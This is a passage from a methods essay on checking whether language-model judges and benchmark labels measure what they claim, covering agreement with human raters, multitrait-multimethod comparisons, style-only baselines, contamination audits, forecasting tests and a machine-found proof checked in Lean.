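*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the others. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to data in which different people labelled different items. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt, so the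 developers' reply is often untrue for a particular task.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which people provide the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 for three experts, but between 0.03 and 0.07 for five crowd workers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the difference.

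Earlier studies found that language-model judges seemed to outperform people on the items people disputed most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested this with summaries of computer code. GPT-4 Turbo showed an apparent advantage, but a comparison using only human ratings produced the same one. The advantage could therefore come from how researchers pooled the ratings and selected the disputed items.

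Models may also agree with one another more than people do. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate how comprehensive legal analyses were. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the people. Each model's correlation with the average human rating was between 0.16 and 0.33, but people who agree so little provide a poor standard, which limits how high these correlations could be. If 0.09 is the reliability of one person's ratings, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. The models' agreement with one another doesn't show that they were right, because they may share the same mistakes.

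### When human-level agreement is enough

If a model agrees with human labellers as well as they agree with one another, that is good evidence that it can replace them, provided the labels are new and the labellers don't share the style the model learned. The model can't have memorised new labels. But if the labellers come from the community whose habits it learned, the agreement could reflect either those habits or good judgement, and the test can't show which.

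In the earlier example of forum comments, two members' ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with each other. A model with a loading of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.95 on the forum's habits would correlate just as strongly with a member's ratings, since 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.72. Judged by agreement alone, the model would look as good as another member, but its correlation with helpfulness would be only 0.25, compared with 0.6 for each member.

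If a judge model's labels will be used to score other models, the judge should also be unrelated to those models, because overall agreement with people can hide favouritism. Suppose people compare a student's answers with a rival's on 1,000 questions and prefer each on 500. One judge wrongly chooses each model 100 times. Another wrongly chooses the student 150 times and the rival 50 times. Both judges match people on 80% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.6, but the second gives the student 600 wins instead of 500.

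A developer can detect this by counting the mistakes in each direction separately. In this example, the biased judge wrongly chooses the student in 30% of the comparisons the student should have lost, and wrongly chooses the rival in 10% of those the student should have won, a difference of 20 points. Li and colleagues found a difference of 17.8 points on human-labelled comparisons involving models related to GPT-4. Asking the judge to be impartial didn't reduce the difference, but adjusting its scores with separate labelled examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

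*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models from different developers may agree because they learned from the same model's output. Outsiders can seldom check whether they did, so it can be hard to tell which models are unrelated.

Human-level agreement is much weaker evidence when the human labels were public before the judge's training cutoff. Suppose a dataset gives the average of ten people's ratings for each item. A model that had memorised the averages would match them perfectly, while each of the ten people would match them only roughly, so the model would seem better than a person. As with the word norms, the remedy is to collect new ratings.

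A model's memory can also mislead when the labels were never published. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) considers texts that name a person but don't give an occupation. If the task is to record what the text supports, the correct label is "cannot determine", but a model that recognises the name may fill in the person's real occupation. Checking that label against the facts wouldn't reveal the error, so the researcher needs people to label the same texts using only what is written there.

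## Comparing labels from different sources

A researcher with only one set of labels can't tell which part of them reflects the construct and which part reflects the people who supplied them. A second set from different people makes this possible. It also helps if both groups rate a quality that the model is not meant to measure.

### Traits and methods

Psychologists developed this kind of comparison for personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) called for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different traits. If a test of honesty agrees with classmates' ratings of honesty, but agrees just as well with their ratings of courtesy, it may measure only how much classmates like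 someone.

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Every score depends on both the trait and the method, so two scores can correlate because they have either one in common. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree clearly better than chance.
- They should agree better than two measures that differ in both trait and method.
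- They should agree better than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same way whichever methods the researcher uses. (This needs at least three traits, since two traits have only one relation.)

Most of the published data they found failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test was unreliable, but reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.48. On its own, the 0.74 could equally mean that courteous children are honest or that classmates rate the children they like highly on everything.

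The methods also have to be independent, which Campbell and Fiske treat as a matter of degree. In their main example, trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, and staff also rated the trainees. For assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated at 0.71 with the teammates' ratings, while the teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 with the trainees' self-ratings. But the staff had seen the other ratings before making theirs, so Campbell and Fiske gave more weight to the 0.46. Seeing those ratings probably doesn't fully explain the 0.71, because the staff had seen the self-ratings too, and their ratings correlated with those at only 0.48.

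Later researchers estimated the effects of trait and method separately by fitting statistical models to such matrices. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to produce a stable solution, and researchers disagree about which one to use. For a small matrix, reading the correlations directly is enough.

### Fault and writing quality

Suppose members of the forum rate a set of posts for fault and for writing quality, and people with no connection to the forum do the same in a survey. A higher fault rating means the narrator was less at fault. Each label loads 0.6 on what it is meant to measure. The forum's labels also load 0.6 on a joking tone, because members go easier on funny narrators and think they write better. The survey labels do not load on tone, and fault, writing quality and tone are unrelated.

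Models A and B from the earlier example now rate fault, with the same loadings. A has 0.2 on fault and 0.9 on tone, and B has 0.8 on fault and 0.1 on tone.

| | Forum, fault | Survey, fault | Forum, writing | Survey, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, fault | – | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Survey, fault | 0.36 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Forum, writing | 0.36 | 0 | – | 0.36 |
| Survey, writing | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | – |
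| Model A's fault ratings | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Model B's fault ratings | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0 |

The labels look suspicious even before anyone tests a model. The forum's fault ratings agree as closely with its prose ratings as with the survey's fault ratings, which violates the third requirement. The survey's fault and prose ratings are uncorrelated, so the connection between fault and writing seems to come from the forum.

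A researcher who had only the forum's fault labels would choose Model A, whose fault ratings correlate with them at 0.66, compared with 0.54 for Model B. Seeing the other columns would reverse that choice. A's fault ratings correlate much better with the forum's writing labels (0.54) than with the survey's fault labels (0.12). A's ratings reflect the forum's taste rather than the writing itself, since they have zero correlation with the survey's writing labels. B's fault ratings agree with both sources' fault labels and with neither source's writing labels.

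In practice, fault and writing quality may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, A would correlate 0.60 with the forum's writing labels and 0.06 with the survey's, while B would correlate 0.30 and 0.24. Each figure is harder to interpret on its own, but the gap between the two sources is still 0.54 for A and 0.06 for B.

The writing labels can reveal a habit only if it affects ratings of both fault and writing. If members tend to side with whoever owns the house, this would distort their verdicts on fault but probably not their opinion of the prose. A model that had learned this habit would show no connection with the forum's writing labels. The only sign of the habit would be that the model agreed less with the survey's fault labels than with the forum's. If the people in the survey also judged funny narrators leniently, A's agreement with their fault labels would be too high as well.

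Campbell and Fiske add that researchers can show that a measure is distinct only from the traits they included. Writing quality is a sensible choice here because a forum's taste is likely to affect it. Testing for a different habit, such as favouring younger narrators, would require another set of ratings.

### The format of a benchmark

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It groups the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and checks whether benchmarks in the same group rank the models alike. The main analysis leaves out eight benchmarks, four because the best models' scores were too close together and four because scores depended on whether a model followed the answer format.

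Except in summarisation, benchmarks of the same ability ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks of different abilities did. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often disagreed. For bias, one benchmark's scores for different groups, such as race and gender, agreed far better than different benchmarks' scores for the same group, and the average correlations differed by 0.72.

In a separate analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference exactly, and free answers graded by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they combined the first two formats and compared them with grading by a judge model, the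 coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and that for concept fell to about zero.

The larger of the two figures is less certain because nearly all the benchmarks that the researchers list as judge-scored test refusal, and none tests reasoning or comprehension. Only refusal benchmarks with another format can show whether the scoring format or the refusal content explains the result. One of these, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the judge-scored refusal tests, which supports the role of format. The result also doesn't depend on one particular judge. When the researchers regraded four benchmarks with a different model, the gap between the two coefficients stayed the same, although they didn't regrade the other benchmarks, which had their own judges.

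BBQ is a test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

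This is good evidence that a high BBQ score isn't specific to low bias, but weaker evidence that BBQ measures reasoning. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on nearly everything. General ability could produce much of the agreement between BBQ and reasoning tests, as well as the agreement among tests of different abilities. The other bias benchmarks also agreed poorly with one another, so a reasoning test could agree with BBQ better than they did without agreeing with it closely.

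Another limit is that developers define their concepts loosely. Two tests of bias may disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things under the same name, and the correlations can't show which. The benchmarks also don't measure every concept in every format. Still, the main findings hold for newer models. With judge models as the format, the gap between the coefficients for format and concept was 0.43 for models from before October 2024 and 0.84 for later ones.

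The study compared formats and concepts, and did not examine whether labels and training data had a common source. But it suggests that a survey used to examine this should ask the forum's question, in the forum's format, about the same text. If the forum chose among five verdicts and the survey used a scale from 1 to 7, a drop in agreement could come from the new format.

### New labels from outside

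The most direct way to separate the evaluation labels from the model's training source is to keep the test items and collect new labels from people who don't use the forum. Collecting new labels from other forum members too is more informative, because a model that memorised the old labels then gets different results from one that learned the forum's style. The next table adds a model that memorised the forum's old fault labels and can do nothing else.

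| | Old forum labels | New forum labels | Survey labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorised the old labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Model A | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

As in the earlier example, testing a model against new labels from the same forum reveals memorisation but not learned style. Model A's agreement falls only when outsiders supply the labels. A real model may have both memorised some labels and learned the style, in which case its agreement would fall with new labels from the forum and fall further with labels from outsiders.

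Careless answers from survey participants, who are paid by the hour, would not explain why A's agreement falls much more than B's. Random error would lower every model's agreement by the same proportion, but A's agreement with the survey labels is 18% of its agreement with the new forum labels, while B's is 89%.

The survey needn't be large. With 100 posts, chance would typically move each correlation by about 0.1, which is much less than the gap between 0.12 and 0.48. Comparing models with closer correlations takes more posts.

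Finding people unconnected with the source is a harder problem. Some survey participants may read the forum, so the researcher should ask whether they do. Others may ask a chatbot for the answer, which the researcher should try to prevent. Outsiders may also share some of the forum's prejudices, and a survey can't reveal those.

### Predicting the labels from style alone

Before collecting new labels, a researcher can train a very simple program to predict the existing labels from features unrelated to the construct. The program's agreement with those labels shows how much a model could gain from style, and it serves as a baseline for the models.

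Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true answer and a false one. Without using the questions, their program classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It used six features of each answer, including its length, the number of negations and the frequency of hedging words. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

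The problem is worse in some benchmarks, such as HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The same six features would rank a random correct answer above a random invented one about 97% of the time. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, they would rank a random correct answer above a random incorrect one only 51% of the time.

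A cue that gives a high baseline may still be relevant. Negation partly reflects TruthfulQA's subject matter, because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. A high baseline also doesn't prove that models use the cue. Namjoo and colleagues removed question pairs until the program's accuracy fell to 52.2%, which left 476 pairs. Fourteen models ranked nearly the same on the old and new versions, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Using random subsets of the same size changed the ranking about as much.

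Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tested whether models use such cues. Simple classifiers, most of which counted words and pairs of words, predicted the labels of 9 out of 19 benchmarks with a kappa above 0.2. The researchers then split each benchmark into items the classifier got right and items it got wrong. Models from several developers did better on the items the classifier got right, but the evidence was moderate, and the researchers note that those items might simply be easier.

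For the forum, the features might be the length of a post, swear words, jokes and apologies. Suppose a program that uses these features matches 700 of 1,000 verdicts, and two language models each match 800. The first model matches 560 of the 700 verdicts that the program matched and 240 of the other 300, or 80% of each group. The second matches 650 and 150, or 93% and 50%. The second model probably relies more on style, or on something that goes with style, and deserves a closer look.

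A low baseline is weak reassurance because, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, it covers only the features the researcher thought of, and a language model can detect many more.

### Changing facts and style separately

An experiment can confirm or rule out what the baseline suggests. In the story of the bicycle, the researcher changed the tone in one version and the facts in another. A full design has all four combinations of tone and facts, and repeating it over many stories shows how strongly a model responds to each. The percentages below are invented and give the share of "at fault" answers from a model and from people outside the forum.

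| Version | Model | People outside the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sold without asking, scornful | 90% | 95% |
| Sold without asking, sorrowful | 60% | 85% |
| Sold with permission, scornful | 50% | 20% |
| Sold with permission, sorrowful | 20% | 10% |

Changing the facts moves the model's answers by 40 percentage points and people's by 75, averaged over both tones. Changing the tone moves the model's answers by 30 points and people's by 10. The facts therefore affect the model's answers too little, and tone affects them three times as much as it affects people's. The human column is needed as the standard for tone, instead of zero, because a careful reader may have some reason to respond to tone.

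This model could closely match people on ordinary posts. If scornful narrators are usually the ones who did something wrong, most posts will resemble the top and bottom rows, where the model differs from people by only 5 and 10 points.

Namjoo and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment. They had a language model write 131 new questions in which the false answer was longer and contained negations and hedges, like TruthfulQA's true answers, while the true answer was a short positive statement. After checking the facts, they tested nine classifiers trained on TruthfulQA to tell true statements from false ones. Each classifier used a language model's internal representation of the text. Five of the nine did worse than guessing. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% on 131 questions written without attention to style. When trained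 on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA instead, it scored 45.0% on the questions with reversed styles.

The classifiers learned TruthfulQA's style along with whatever they learned about truth, and the style misled them. This shows how learning from a label's source can create a preference for the source's style. But the classifiers were small programs trained directly on the benchmark, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would make the same mistakes.

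Some tests vary only the style. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) includes logic problems with premises rewritten in the style of the Bible, and the model decides whether a conclusion follows from each premise. If the rewriting changed a model's answers, that would show the model depends on style, but a model could also give the same answers because it ignores the premise.

As with the rewritten forum posts, the new versions may differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. They also deliberately include combinations that seldom occur. They are good evidence about how a model reaches its verdicts, but they don't measure its accuracy on everyday posts.

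### Searching the training data

When developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, researchers can search it for the test posts, retellings of them and other threads from the same forum. If they find 50,000 other threads but none of the test posts, the model probably did not memorise the verdicts, but it may well have learned the forum's style.

Some routes, such as a vote-based filter or shared annotators, leave no forum text in the training data. To find them, a researcher has to read the developers' account of how they chose and produced that data.

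An audit shows that a model could have learned from a source, but not how much it learned. Measuring the effect requires training the same model with and without the forum's pages. Few people can afford to do this with a large model, and results from a small model may not apply to a large one.

For models without public training data, outsiders have to rely on the developer's stated cutoff. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) warns that this date is not a list of the documents a model trained on. The study compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after the model's stated cutoff, and the success rates differed by only 0.016 (95% interval −0.053 to 0.085). The two periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, and the researchers do not treat the result as a measure of contamination.

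### Answers that nobody had yet

Some criteria did not exist when the model was trained. Labels on new forum posts are one example, but they still come from the same community. Later events are more independent, because whether a company makes a profit next year doesn't depend on forum members' taste.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says the best way to test a forecaster is to ask questions that are still open, wait for the outcomes, and then score the predictions. This is slow, so researchers often use past events and try to hide the outcomes from the model. Information still leaks in because web pages carry the wrong dates, search tools were trained on later text, and models were trained on text about some events that happened after their stated cutoffs.

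*WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, applies a cautious rule to questions about past events. It excludes a question for a model if the question opened before that model's cutoff, since early reports may have hinted at the outcome. Without such a rule, the newest models can look better than they are because they have read about more of the period. Questions about future events, however, can no longer be used as tests once their outcomes are known, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes.

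A researcher has to score a model's forecasts against actual outcomes. If the researcher instead used the average forecast on a prediction website, the model could score well because it had learned how that site's members think. A model may also score well by following a simple rule, such as predicting that nothing will change, so the researcher should compare the model with that rule. The choice of questions can affect the score too, because forecasting sites favour topics that keen forecasters find interesting.

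In mathematics, a proof of an open problem can serve as a criterion. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. The conjecture states that if the polynomial has degree d and variance v, at least one bit has an influence of at least some fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. It implies that an ordinary computer never needs exponentially more looks at the input than a quantum computer to answer a yes-or-no question correctly on all but a small fraction of inputs.

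In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, completed the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that human experts have read and understood the proof.

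A shared source can't explain this success, because the model couldn't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and prose style doesn't affect Lean's check. Human readers can be less reliable in this respect, and Aaronson recalls writing in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about.

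The model had certainly learned from earlier mathematics. PSI credits ideas from several researchers, and in August 2026 a group at Stanford had settled the question for quantum algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Using earlier work to prove something new is part of mathematical ability, so this is not an objection.

The proof doesn't give a success rate. We can't tell from one solved problem how many others the system tried and failed to solve, and mathematicians' favourite conjectures are not a random sample of mathematics. Aaronson also doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed and how much the model inside it did. The conjecture is now useless as a test for future models because PSI has published the proof online. This kind of criterion also works only where a program can check the answer, so it can't be used for quarrels.

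### From results to claims

No single design separates all the explanations for a model's agreement with a forum's verdicts, so what a researcher can claim depends on the combination of results. The last two rows cover abilities that can be tested against a later outcome or by a formal check.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement with published forum labels, and no other evidence | The model matches this answer key | Memorised labels or learned style may explain the match |
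| Much lower agreement with new labels from the same forum on the same posts | The model memorised some of the old labels | Members' opinions may have changed |
| High agreement with new forum labels, but much less with outsiders' labels, while other models lose little | The model predicts this forum | Outsiders may have understood the question differently |
| High agreement on fault with both groups, and little with either group's ratings of the writing | The model predicts what people in general say about fault | Most people may make the same mistake |
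| High agreement only where a style-only program also matches the labels | The model probably relies on style | Those posts may be easier |
| Answers follow changes in the facts about as much as outsiders' answers do, and changes in tone no more than theirs | The model bases its verdicts mainly on what happened | The rewritten posts may not be typical |
| Forecasts of later events beat a simple rule | The model can predict events of that kind | The questions may be a poor sample |
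| A proof checker accepts a proof of an open problem | The system can prove at least some new results | The success rate is unknown |
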